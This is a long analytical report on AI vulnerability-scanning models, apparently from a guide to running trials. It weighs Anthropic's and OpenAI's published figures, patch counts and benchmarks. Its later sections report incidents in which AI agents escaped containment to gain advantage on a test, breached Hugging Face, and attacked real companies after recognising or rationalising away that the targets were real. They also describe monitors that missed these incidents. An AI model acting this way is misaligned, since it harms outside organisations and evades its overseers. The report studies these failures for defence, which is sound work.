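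Zhang and colleagues also gave two AI coding agents, both running the early-2025 model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a proof of each flaw and asked for a patch. Two people reviewed the patches that passed all the automatic checks and rejected 20 of 53 from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. Some patches hid the crash without removing its cause. Others changed what the program did, including one that made an image library draw the wrong colours at the edges. Newer models may do better, but a company should count a flaw as fixed only after a person has checked the patch.

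DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and compared it with bug bounties, which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. But a "task" could be a proof, a patch, a judgement on a bug report or a correct pairing, so one flaw could involve several tasks. The teams spent $359,000 in total, or about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted flaws they found. That figure overstates what a single system would spend per flaw, because seven teams were searching for the same flaws. The runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025), reported $181 per point, which can't be compared with either figure.

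These costs cover computing but not the time people spend checking the results. In the patching experiment, the two agents' use of the model cost $341, while the manual review took two person-weeks. For most companies, staff time will be the larger expense.

The systems were also useful outside the contest. Cybersecurity Dive reports that the finalists found 83 flaws in important open-source software under a follow-up prize scheme that ended in March 2026.

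### A one-page set of criteria

The table gives an example for the accounting company. The pass marks are illustrative, and a company whose software runs medical devices would want stricter ones. The rule on outside code follows a practice at Anthropic, which aims to have people review its reports before sending them to maintainers.

The company should also decide in advance what a mixed result means. For example, a tool that passes everything except recall might still be useful alongside the existing scanner, but not as a replacement for it. Good performance can't make up for a failure on permission, harm, data or logs.

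| Area | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Permission | Someone with authority over each system has approved the test in writing. |
| Recall | The tool finds at least 70 of 100 new planted flaws. An unfinished scan counts as finding nothing. |
| Precision | The lower end of the 95% interval is at least 60%, after removing duplicates and planted flaws. |
| Baseline | The tool finds at least ten planted flaws that a public model misses with the same time and budget. |
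| Severity | At least 80% of ratings match the blind reviewers' ratings, and the tool rates no critical flaw as low. |
| Staff time | Triage takes at most three hours per confirmed flaw, including time spent on false reports. |
| Fixes | Within 30 days, at least 80% of confirmed high and critical flaws have a patch that a person has checked. |
| Harm | The tool causes no outage, damages no data outside the test copy and contacts no system outside the test order. |
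| Data | The vendor has confirmed in writing how long it keeps prompts, who may read them and that it won't train on them. |
| Logs | Every action in a planned test appears in the company's log, and the vendor's staff-access log is on if the vendor offers one. |
| Outside code | A person confirms each flaw before the company reports it to a maintainer. |
| Stopping | The trial ends after six weeks, when the budget runs out or at the 31st missed planted flaw. Any harm pauses it at once. |
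| Decision | A named manager outside the testing team applies these rules, and the auditor holds a hash of this page and the answer key. |

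## What the previews have reported

On 22 May 2026, about six weeks after Project Glasswing began, Anthropic published the project's first results. It reported that its roughly 50 partners had used Claude Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity flaws, though elsewhere it credited this total to itself and the partners together. Most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, and several said they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before.

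Anthropic didn't say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, or how many reports they had rejected. It explained that details could endanger users who hadn't yet installed the patches. That is a good reason to withhold descriptions of the flaws, but an attacker would learn very little from how many reports a company had checked and rejected, or how many flaws it had fixed.

### Cloudflare and Mozilla

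Anthropic gave figures for two organisations. One of them, Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them high or critical. Its team considered the model's rate of false reports better than that of human testers, but Anthropic's update includes neither rate. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* presents the team's opinion as fact, stating that the model beat human testers.

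Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox 150 browser while testing Mythos Preview, according to Anthropic. This result is more useful because Mozilla knows the code and repaired every flaw in the count. Anthropic says Mozilla had found less than a tenth as many flaws in Firefox 148 with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, which means at most 27. The comparison would be fairer if both models had examined the same version with the same budget. Anthropic doesn't say how much time or money went into either search, or how many false reports Mozilla had to check.

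Anthropic also cited a report by the UK's AI Security Institute that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's cyber ranges, which simulate attacks with many steps. This is better evidence of skill than a partner's impression because the institute can give its own tests to every model. But the ranges measure skill at attacking, and a defender also needs accurate reports and working patches.

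### How many open-source flaws have patches

The most complete figures come from Anthropic's own scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. By May, Mythos Preview had reported 6,202 flaws that it rated high or critical. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, had assessed 1,752 of them. They judged 1,587 (90.6%) to be real and 1,094 (62.4%) to be high or critical, so more than a third of the assessed flaws were either not real or less serious than the model had rated them.

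Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and estimated the scan had already found nearly 3,900 serious flaws. The estimate holds only if the 1,752 were typical of the rest, and Anthropic didn't say it had picked them at random.

The next table compares the first public version of Anthropic's dashboard with the version of 2 November. It covers flaws of every severity.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
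| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, but the number without a patch tripled. Anthropic's count of reported flaws rose by between six and seven for each additional patch.

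In May, Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of patches: maintainers hadn't had the reports for long, some had probably fixed flaws without announcing it, and many already had too much work. The first reason was much weaker by November. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, 967 of those reports would still have had no known patch more than five months later, unless Anthropic had since withdrawn some of them.

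Anthropic also said in May that serious bugs took two weeks to patch on average. That average can cover only patched bugs, which at that point were 75 of the 530 serious ones. Bugs that stay open for months don't raise the average until they are patched.

Many flaws haven't reached a maintainer. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 possible flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. Only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers after this review. Anthropic says many confirmed flaws are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. Another 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without an independent check, in some cases at the maintainers' request.

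Only about 530 of the 1,596 flaws reported by May were of high or critical severity, but the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes the 1,596 as part of the 10,000 serious ones.

### Where outsiders disagree with Anthropic's figures

According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), the 94.2% includes duplicates and real bugs that a maintainer is unlikely to fix, for example because an attacker could rarely reach the code, so it is not the share of findings that maintainers needed to hear about. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable but slower measure of impact. The firms are independent of the maintainers, but Anthropic engaged them.

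*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) describes a very different result for Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used data transfer tool. Of the five findings Mythos produced for curl, three were false, one was a bug with no effect on security, and one was a real vulnerability. If each finding had an independent 90% chance of being a real vulnerability, a result this poor would occur less than once in 2,000 trials, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. A more likely one is that projects differ. A carefully examined project may have few flaws left to find, so false reports make up a larger share of the total.

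Garrity, who works at VulnCheck, also compared severity ratings. Among the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Maintainers may underrate flaws in their own software, and those who publish a rating may not be typical. But the outside firms' results in May also suggest that Claude rates severity too high. A company that used the model's ratings to plan repairs would probably prioritize too many flaws.

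One of Garrity's arguments is weaker because it relies on a count of withdrawn findings, which can still describe real flaws. Anthropic's public ledger lists a hash for each finding. Editing a finding's details produces a new hash and a new entry, so Anthropic marks the old entry as withdrawn. Garrity doubted the share of confirmed findings because the ledger had 247 withdrawn or duplicate findings and only 202 fixed ones.

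The other discrepancies Garrity found are harder to explain. At the time, Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched findings, while its ledger showed 202. The ledger linked 82 CVE numbers to findings, but a separate list of CVEs had 70. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals and disclosed the correction, after finding that many reported flaws were duplicates of its other findings.

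Once Anthropic reveals a finding, anyone can check its details against the hash in the ledger, but a match doesn't prove that the flaw was real or that Claude rated it correctly.

### A patch can take time to reach users

"Patched" can mean that a fix has been released or only that it has been added to a project's public code. In February, Joe (2026), a contributor to a public security mailing list, looked for the fixes to flaws that Anthropic had just described. The fix for cgif, a library for making GIF images, was in a new release. The fix for Ghostscript, a program that reads PDF files, was in the project's public code but not yet in any release. At that stage, an attacker can study the change to work out the flaw while most users have no update to install.

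A released fix may still not reach users, because many people get their software through a distributor. In October, The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reported that two major versions of Linux still lacked fixes for a flaw in how Linux handles network connections. The flaw scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, and Anthropic said it had used the flaw to take full control of some servers. Anthropic acknowledges that its count of patches doesn't show how many users have installed them.

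### Claude Security and Codex Security

Companies can fix their own code much faster. Within three weeks of the launch of Claude Security, the scanning product that followed the Claude Code Security preview, customers had used it with Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies not having to coordinate with volunteers. It didn't publish how many customers there were, how many reports they rejected or how severe the flaws were, so the figure suggests heavy use but doesn't show how well the tool works.

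OpenAI's scanner, Codex Security, has larger totals but the same gap. It entered a research preview in March, and by June it had processed more than 30 million code changes in over 30,000 projects, SecurityWeek reported. Human reviewers had confirmed more than 70,000 fixes, and another 500,000 findings had "resolved automatically", so people had confirmed about one in eight of these results. The resolved findings may include closed false alarms as well as repaired flaws.

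### What OpenAI's 95.0% measures

OpenAI reported that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber completed 95.0% of requests for advanced offensive work, compared with 1.5% for GPT‑5.6 Sol and 2.0% for Sol with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI describes the test as a measure of how often a model will respond, so a model that answered every request with code that didn't work could score 100%.

The test addresses a real complaint from researchers, who had told OpenAI that GPT‑5.5‑Cyber kept refusing legitimate work. But defenders need correct answers, and the percentage doesn't measure correctness. It also can't show whether the model helps the right people, because an attacker could send the same requests and get the same answers. OpenAI kept the test internal and didn't publish the number of requests, so nobody outside the company can repeat it. Axios reported the percentages without testing the models itself.

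OpenAI's tests of skill gave more mixed results. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored lower than Sol on finding flaws and writing reports. Sol also did best on ExploitBench, in which a model has 300 turns to develop a known flaw in Chrome into a full attack, though the gap narrowed with 600 turns. GPT‑5.6‑Cyber did best in two other comparisons, one on building exploits and one on finding new flaws and judging their severity.

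The scores other than the 95.0% suggest using Sol to review code and write reports, and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber for work that Sol refuses. A company that saw only the 95.0% would probably choose GPT‑5.6‑Cyber for everything. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the comparisons in which its new model did worse.

### The Chrome flaw and the 400 kernel flaws

OpenAI also used GPT‑5.6‑Cyber to look for flaws in real software, and it found one, CVE-2026-15903, in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. V8 speeds up code by leaving out checks that seem unnecessary. Here it wrongly skipped a check when converting values to whole numbers, so an undefined value could become an unexpectedly large number. If a page used that number to pick an item from a list, V8 could treat the number as in range and skip a second check. An attacker could then read or overwrite memory outside the list.

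The attacker would still be inside a sandbox within V8, but the model found a second flaw that allowed an escape from it. OpenAI's researchers checked both flaws and reported them, and Google fixed CVE-2026-15903. The fix is stronger evidence than any of OpenAI's own scores because Google had to agree that its browser was flawed.

In the same announcement, OpenAI made the much larger claim that the model had found more than 400 flaws in "a popular operating system kernel", the core program that controls a computer. Each could let a user gain powers they shouldn't have. OpenAI didn't name the kernel or say how many of the flaws the kernel's developers had confirmed. It was still working with them on fixes, which is a fair reason for secrecy, but readers in August couldn't verify the number.

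Some earlier results from the programme are easier to check. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in June that OpenAI's models had found a 23-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and five exploitable bugs in the V8 JavaScript engine. In dnsmasq, a small program that many networks use to look up addresses, Codex flagged code matching four of six flaws that later received CVE numbers. This is one of the few results that show how many flaws the tool missed, though six flaws are too few to give a reliable detection rate.

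In May, OpenAI's report of a Firefox flaw it had found with GPT‑5.5 led Mozilla to patch the flaw two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest that pays people to break into software. Five of the six teams or individuals registered to attack Firefox then withdrew. If they withdrew because of the patch, several people had already found the same flaw independently and knew how to exploit it, but the entrants may have had other reasons.

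### GPT‑6 Cyber on Linux and Firefox

In November OpenAI named Linux as the kernel it had tested. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes an automated system in which some AI agents search the kernel for flaws and later stages confirm them, try to exploit them and write patches. The system identified 1,724 flaws and built working exploits for 948 (55%). Each exploit let someone with an ordinary account take full control of the machine. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) adds that the system used at least ten previously unknown techniques.

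A working exploit is good evidence because it leaves little room for opinion about whether an attacker can take control of the test machine. But the 55% is a share of the flaws the system identified, so it doesn't measure how many it missed. The 948 may also overlap with the 400 kernel flaws from August, so adding the two figures could count some flaws twice.

The same system running on GPT‑5.6 Sol exploited only 166 flaws, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). This comparison is better than most because OpenAI changed only the model. However, Sol is an older model, so the difference reflects both the newer generation and the security training. GPT‑6 Astra, the general model of the same generation as GPT‑6 Cyber, would have been a better baseline for measuring the effect of that training, especially since Irregular found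 little difference between the two except on long tasks. Sol may also have refused some of the work, unless OpenAI removed its trained refusals for the test.

The run cost $1.2 million at OpenAI's API prices. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, puts this at roughly $1,280 per flaw. That is cheap for an exploit that gives full control of a Linux machine, but the figure excludes the cost of having people review the patches.

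Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, notes that people were already publicly discussing a third of the 948 flaws, which would leave about 630 new ones. The headline overstates OpenAI's claim, which is that its system generated patches. Those patches protect users only after the kernel's maintainers accept them and users install them. OpenAI says the maintainers are moving quickly.

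The kernel maintainers were already busy. In July, the kernel team published 432 CVEs in two days, according to SC Media's *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs* (2026). Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, argued that reviewing and patching each one separately was becoming impractical. Almost any kernel bug with some effect on security can get a CVE, so the number sounds worse than it is, but maintainers still have to deal with the reports. They describe themselves as "completely overwhelmed" in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

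The Firefox results had a clearer outside check. GPT‑6 Cyber produced evidence for 81 previously unknown flaws that Mozilla itself rated as high severity, and showed that 30 known problems were worse than thought. Mozilla began releasing fixes soon afterwards. Finding many flaws doesn't mean that few remain. Mozilla had already found 271 in the spring with Mythos Preview, and that search must have missed any of the 81 that were there at the time, though some may have arrived with newer code.

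### Who chose the measures

| Result | Who chose the measure | Comparison | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10,000 flaws found in Glasswing | Anthropic and its partners | Some partners' earlier pace | None published |
| 94.2% of reviewed open-source findings confirmed | Anthropic | None | Firms engaged by Anthropic |
| 271 Firefox flaws | Mozilla, as Anthropic reports it | An older model on an older version | Mozilla fixed them |
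| 95.0% of requests completed | OpenAI | Two of OpenAI's other models | None |
| 948 Linux exploits | OpenAI | GPT‑5.6 Sol in the same system | Kernel maintainers, as they review the reports |
| 81 Firefox flaws | OpenAI, using Mozilla's severity ratings | None | Mozilla rated them |

Neither vendor announced a pass mark for any of these results in advance, so each could choose which figures to lead with after seeing them.

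Public benchmarks reduce this problem because someone else has written the tasks. On ExploitGym, an academic test of turning known flaws into exploits, GPT‑6 Cyber scored 48.5% and GPT‑5.6‑Cyber scored 32.1%. In August, OpenAI was using its own implementation of the benchmark, so other companies' scores may not be comparable. Anthropic, which had supported the development of both ExploitGym and ExploitBench, reported in May that Mythos Preview led on both.

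### Whose results get published

The vendors choose who takes part and which results to publish. Anthropic's May report includes Cloudflare's 2,000 bugs and a bank that used Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, but it doesn't include any partner for whom the model did badly. "Several" of about 50 partners found bugs ten times as fast. If "several" means five, the other 45 could have gained a lot or almost nothing. OpenAI's August announcement quotes one early customer, the security firm SpecterOps, which completed work in under a day that earlier models hadn't managed in weeks. OpenAI doesn't say how many customers tried the model or how often it failed.

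Partners have reasons to stay silent about a poor trial. A company that says a tool found nothing may invite attackers to look for flaws themselves, and one that hopes for early access to the next model has little to gain by criticising this one. Outsiders cannot tell how many poor trials there were.

Cloudflare and Mozilla are also unusual in having engineers who can check hundreds of reports and write patches. A smaller company with the same tool might end up with a long list of flaws and nobody to fix them. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access favours companies that can afford expensive contracts, while independent maintainers are left to receive the reports.

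Schneier goes further and says it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, but his short post includes no test results to support this. The tests Anthropic cited in May are evidence against his claim. Mythos Preview led on ExploitGym and ExploitBench, and the security platform XBOW called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own web exploit benchmark. But ExploitGym and ExploitBench start from a known flaw, so they are weaker evidence of which model is best at finding new ones.

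### What a fixed flaw is worth

A badly designed trial can still make software safer. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library used by billions of devices, and built an exploit that could forge the certificates that prove a website's identity. An attacker could have used it to run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The project has patched the flaw, and anyone who installs the update is safer, regardless of who chose Anthropic's success measures or how many other trials failed. Firefox's users likewise benefit from Mozilla's 271 fixes, whether or not the trial had a control group.

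This is good evidence that the programmes are more than publicity. It doesn't show that the restricted model was necessary, because someone else might have found the same flaw. VulnCheck describes a flaw in OpenSSL, another security library, that the company AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. Garrity counted 18 findings in Anthropic's ledger that already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. Those reports gave maintainers extra work without making users any safer.

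The value of a fix also depends on what else the maintainer could have done with the time. Fixing the wolfSSL flaw was clearly worth it. This is less clear for the many findings that Claude rates as serious and maintainers don't. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly so that they have time to write patches.

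## Where the safeguards have failed or fall short

Only Anthropic's chosen partners were supposed to use Claude Mythos Preview, the model behind the results the company published in May. But outsiders had reportedly been using it since 7 April, the day Anthropic announced it.

### Outsiders with access to Mythos Preview

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Mythos and used it regularly. The article cited documents and an unnamed source, and according to SiliconANGLE (2026), screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account. The group relied partly on a member who worked for Anthropic as an outside contractor, according to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

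Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access to its Mythos model "through one of our third-party vendor environments" and said it had no sign of activity beyond that environment. Other outlets, including The Standard in *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*, repeated Bloomberg's findings without independently confirming them. Outsiders very probably reached the model, but the claim that they didn't use it for security work is less certain because it comes from Bloomberg's unnamed source.

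Anthropic doesn't appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. It is unclear whether Anthropic noticed the outsiders before Bloomberg did, when their access ended or what changed at the supplier. In August, Anthropic said it had reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights or customer data. The reduction was part of a security effort that began in early April, so Bloomberg's report can't have prompted the effort.

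David Lindner, the security chief at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He may be right about the general risk, but the reported route in this case was through one of Anthropic's suppliers, so stricter vetting of the partners wouldn't have blocked it. Lindner also said that China must already have the model, but gave no evidence.

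### Stolen credentials

In September, Anthropic linked some misuse to credentials stolen from business customers, but it didn't say how many customers this affected or whether any of them had reduced safeguards.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one such theft. Criminals broke into several companies' software suppliers and found the companies' AI API keys. One attacker then used a stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain. A company that supervises its own staff carefully can therefore still lose a key through a supplier.

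The Cyber Verification Program's limits on API keys could have cut this attack short, but they don't cover customers outside the programme.

Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable or Mythos models between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers it caught used its less capable models. This is some evidence that the extra safeguards work, but Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had been available for less than three months by the end of that period. Anthropic can also report only the misuse it detected.

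METR (2026), an independent evaluator of AI models, disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its API keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. METR believes the attackers saw no sensitive information, and it has since invested more in security. The key worked only for public models. A key to a model with reduced safeguards would have been much more useful to an attacker.

A vendor can also let in the wrong people without any theft, as OpenAI did through its Daybreak Blue verification error.

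### The Hugging Face breach

Access controls can't help when an authorised agent goes beyond its assigned task. In July, Hugging Face detected an intrusion into part of its production systems. The intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no evidence of tampering with the public models it hosts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The company reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it.

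Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Two of its models, one unreleased, had been trying to get information that would help them do well on a test, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). OpenAI later reported that the models had got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet and also broken into some of OpenAI's internal systems.

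OpenAI committed to a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It tightened the network limits on its research systems, began regular automated security tests and expanded its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It also trained GPT‑6 Cyber to keep to authorised targets.

OpenAI said in August that GPT‑5.6‑Cyber, the model it was then offering to Daybreak Red customers, had played no part in the breach. It was also "strongly encouraging" Daybreak customers to switch Codex from full access to automatic review, but it announced no requirement to do so.

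### Four incidents with Claude

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own security test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three incidents in which a model had broken into the systems of a real organisation, and described them on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

All three took place in test environments built by Irregular, the lab that later compared GPT‑6 Cyber with GPT‑6 Astra. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the internet was available because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

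In September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident. The company's first search had missed some transcripts, which it found while collecting material for METR. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

| Model | What it did | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems | Tried to abort the task, couldn't, and then attacked |
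| Claude Opus 4.7 | Copied user data in bulk and deleted records at a real company | Recognised that the company was real, but continued in all four runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems ran, then entered a security company's database | Kept concluding that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into outside accounts | Stopped once it concluded that they were real |

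Nobody was watching the runs live, though they lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, which would have left time to intervene. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything either. Unlike the Microsoft customers whose Copilot logs were missing entries, Anthropic had the transcripts, but it usually reviewed only a sample of them afterwards.

In a letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office criticised the company for leaving the earliest incident undetected for about three months. The office also argued that nothing in Anthropic's response suggested the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The fourth incident strengthens this criticism, because it happened in January and Anthropic didn't find it until August.

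In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. By September it had changed its mind, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. It now also blamed two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on and were willing to cause harm to finish a task.

Anthropic tested the models by restarting them partway through the transcripts and changing the evidence they saw. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm but still attacked. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The internal research model's decision to stop may have been luck, since it usually continued its attack when Anthropic reran it.

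Opus 4.7 responded better. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Newer models also did better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The models acted only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what these rates mean for real systems.

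Anthropic stopped its security tests of unreleased models while it added protections. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company also paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. A new classifier monitors tests as they run. If a model tries to leave its environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

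Anthropic also checked whether monitors would have caught the three July incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught the behaviour, and the ordinary cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three. But monitors that read the models' reasoning after the fact missed the Mythos 5 incident, because that reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. A company that uses an AI system to review its agents' logs should have it check the network records too, rather than rely on an agent's account of where it is running.

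METR agreed to investigate all four incidents, initially for eight weeks. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's researchers had received employee-level access to Anthropic's internal systems. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings yet, so most of the detail about the incidents still comes from Anthropic.

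### What the incidents mean for a customer's trial

These incidents all happened while the companies were testing how well their models could attack, not in a customer's trial. Anthropic had deliberately turned off the filters it puts on its public models. It also hadn't told the models being tested which systems were off limits. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has asked Claude to carry out an attack.

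That reassurance is weaker for a penetration tester. Someone with Red Team Access uses a Mythos model with reduced safeguards to attack systems. The incidents show that capable models can attack third parties without anyone intending it, though not how often an agent would do so under those conditions.

In a separate case, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a security test. It reported on 4 August that the model had taken a series of unauthorised actions online.

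Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. Several would also suit the accounting company's login test:

- The sandbox should have no internet access by default. Someone should check this before every test.
- The task should be possible. If the test server is offline, an agent may look for another way to finish the job.
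- The prompt should name the permitted targets and actions, and give limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has set up the network wrongly, while "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- A monitor that knows the limits should watch the agent live, alert a person and end the test if the agent breaks them.

The company should also check that a made-up target doesn't share its name with a real business. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in its exercise.

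Anthropic said in August that it was developing similar practices for partners with access to Mythos 5. Organisations in its two higher tiers now attest that they restrict outgoing connections, but they could be mistaken. Irregular's environment was more open than its users believed.

If a customer's agent breaks into another company, the victim may go to the police before it knows who is responsible, as Hugging Face did. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A small firm can't count on the same goodwill, and would need its log and written authorisation to show what the agent was supposed to do.

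### The withdrawal of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

A trial can also fail because the provider withdraws the model. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to block foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic couldn't verify users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) described frustration across the security and technology industries.

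The order came after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Customers who had followed every rule lost access to Mythos 5 because of a weakness in a different product.

The order didn't cover Mythos Preview, which Glasswing partners reportedly kept. This gave them a fallback, though a partner that had moved its work to Mythos 5 on 9 June would have had to move it back within days.

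In late June, the government let some "trusted" US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining export controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had added safeguards. But not everyone regained access at once. On 1 July, Anthropic said it could release Mythos 5 to US organisations and would coordinate with the government to expand access to other Glasswing partners, including those abroad.

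A US company that began a six-week trial of Mythos 5 on 9 June could have lost nearly three of those weeks, and a European company could have lost more. Vendors' contracts already allow them to suspend a programme, and a government can impose that decision on a vendor, much as a court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs. A company can't prevent an interruption, but its criteria can state whether one extends the trial or ends it.

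Anthropic now reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. This may make another sudden order less likely for approved users, since officials will already know who they are. Approval doesn't guarantee continued access, and foreign companies have more reason to worry about losing it than American ones.

### Open-weight models

Vendors can restrict only the models they control. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, so no vendor vets the users or sees their prompts, and nobody can withdraw the model once people have copies.

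The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models were six to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. If that gap also applied to restricted models, attackers could have expected an open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview in October or November 2026, and could expect one comparable to GPT‑6 Cyber by May or June 2027. These dates are only a rough guide, because an overall gap doesn't show that any particular open model has the same skills as a restricted one.

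A six-month delay is useful if defenders can fix their software in that time. Mozilla did so with the Firefox flaws it found using Mythos Preview. Other open-source maintainers have had more trouble keeping up with Anthropic's reports. Attackers with an open model might soon be able to find many of the same flaws before maintainers fix them.

Attackers don't always need the strongest models. Anthropic's threat report describes a spying operation that used Claude to target more than 20 organisations, and links it to Russia. Other attackers worked alone. Anthropic says publicly available software now provides much of what an attacker needs to run such an operation with AI agents.

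Open models also help defenders. Hugging Face used an open Chinese model on its own machines to respond to the July breach, so it didn't need to apply to a vendor or send that vendor evidence about its compromised systems.

### Whether an admitted company is ready

Kale (2026) argues in *The waitlist is not the control* that "vendor admission is not enterprise readiness for cyber AI". On this view, a company that passes a vendor's vetting still needs its own guardrails.

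The incidents support Kale. Anthropic and Irregular knew far more about these models than most customers do, and they still ran them on an open network without monitoring them closely enough. An ordinary company can get Defense Access by proving its identity and describing its work, which doesn't show that it has an isolated server, people who will read the alerts, or developers with time to fix what the model finds.

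The argument applies less strongly to the higher tiers, where Anthropic asks who approves each test and how the organisation secures its devices. But even there, the evidence it lists is about whether a team can attack safely, so a team could meet every requirement and still produce 500 findings that nobody fixes.

OpenAI acknowledges in its application form that its vetting won't prevent all misuse, so it combines vetting with other controls. It said in August that it accepts the remaining risk because it considers wide access for defenders crucial to speeding up and automating their work.

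This is a reasonable defence of imperfect vetting, because a control that stops some attackers is worth having. But it doesn't address Kale's point about readiness, because identity checks and legal attestations do little to stop an honest company from running an agent badly. OpenAI's advice on sandboxes and permission profiles would help more, but only if the customer follows it.

### Defenders who are left out

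In response to the breach, Delangue instead called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere" in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Hugging Face's business is hosting openly shared models, so he has a commercial interest in openness, but his company had also just been breached by a model that outsiders couldn't use.

The case for wider access starts from the fact that attackers also target organisations that haven't been admitted to a programme. A small hospital may run the same kinds of systems as a Glasswing partner but have far fewer people to protect them. Lindner expects smaller companies to suffer disproportionately from AI-assisted attacks and thinks defenders who don't use AI have no chance of keeping up.

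But Lindner also warned that each new member made it more likely that Mythos would reach someone who shouldn't have it. If Anthropic had admitted 5,000 organisations in April instead of about 50, many more defenders could have searched their code, but attackers would have had far more employee and contractor logins to steal.

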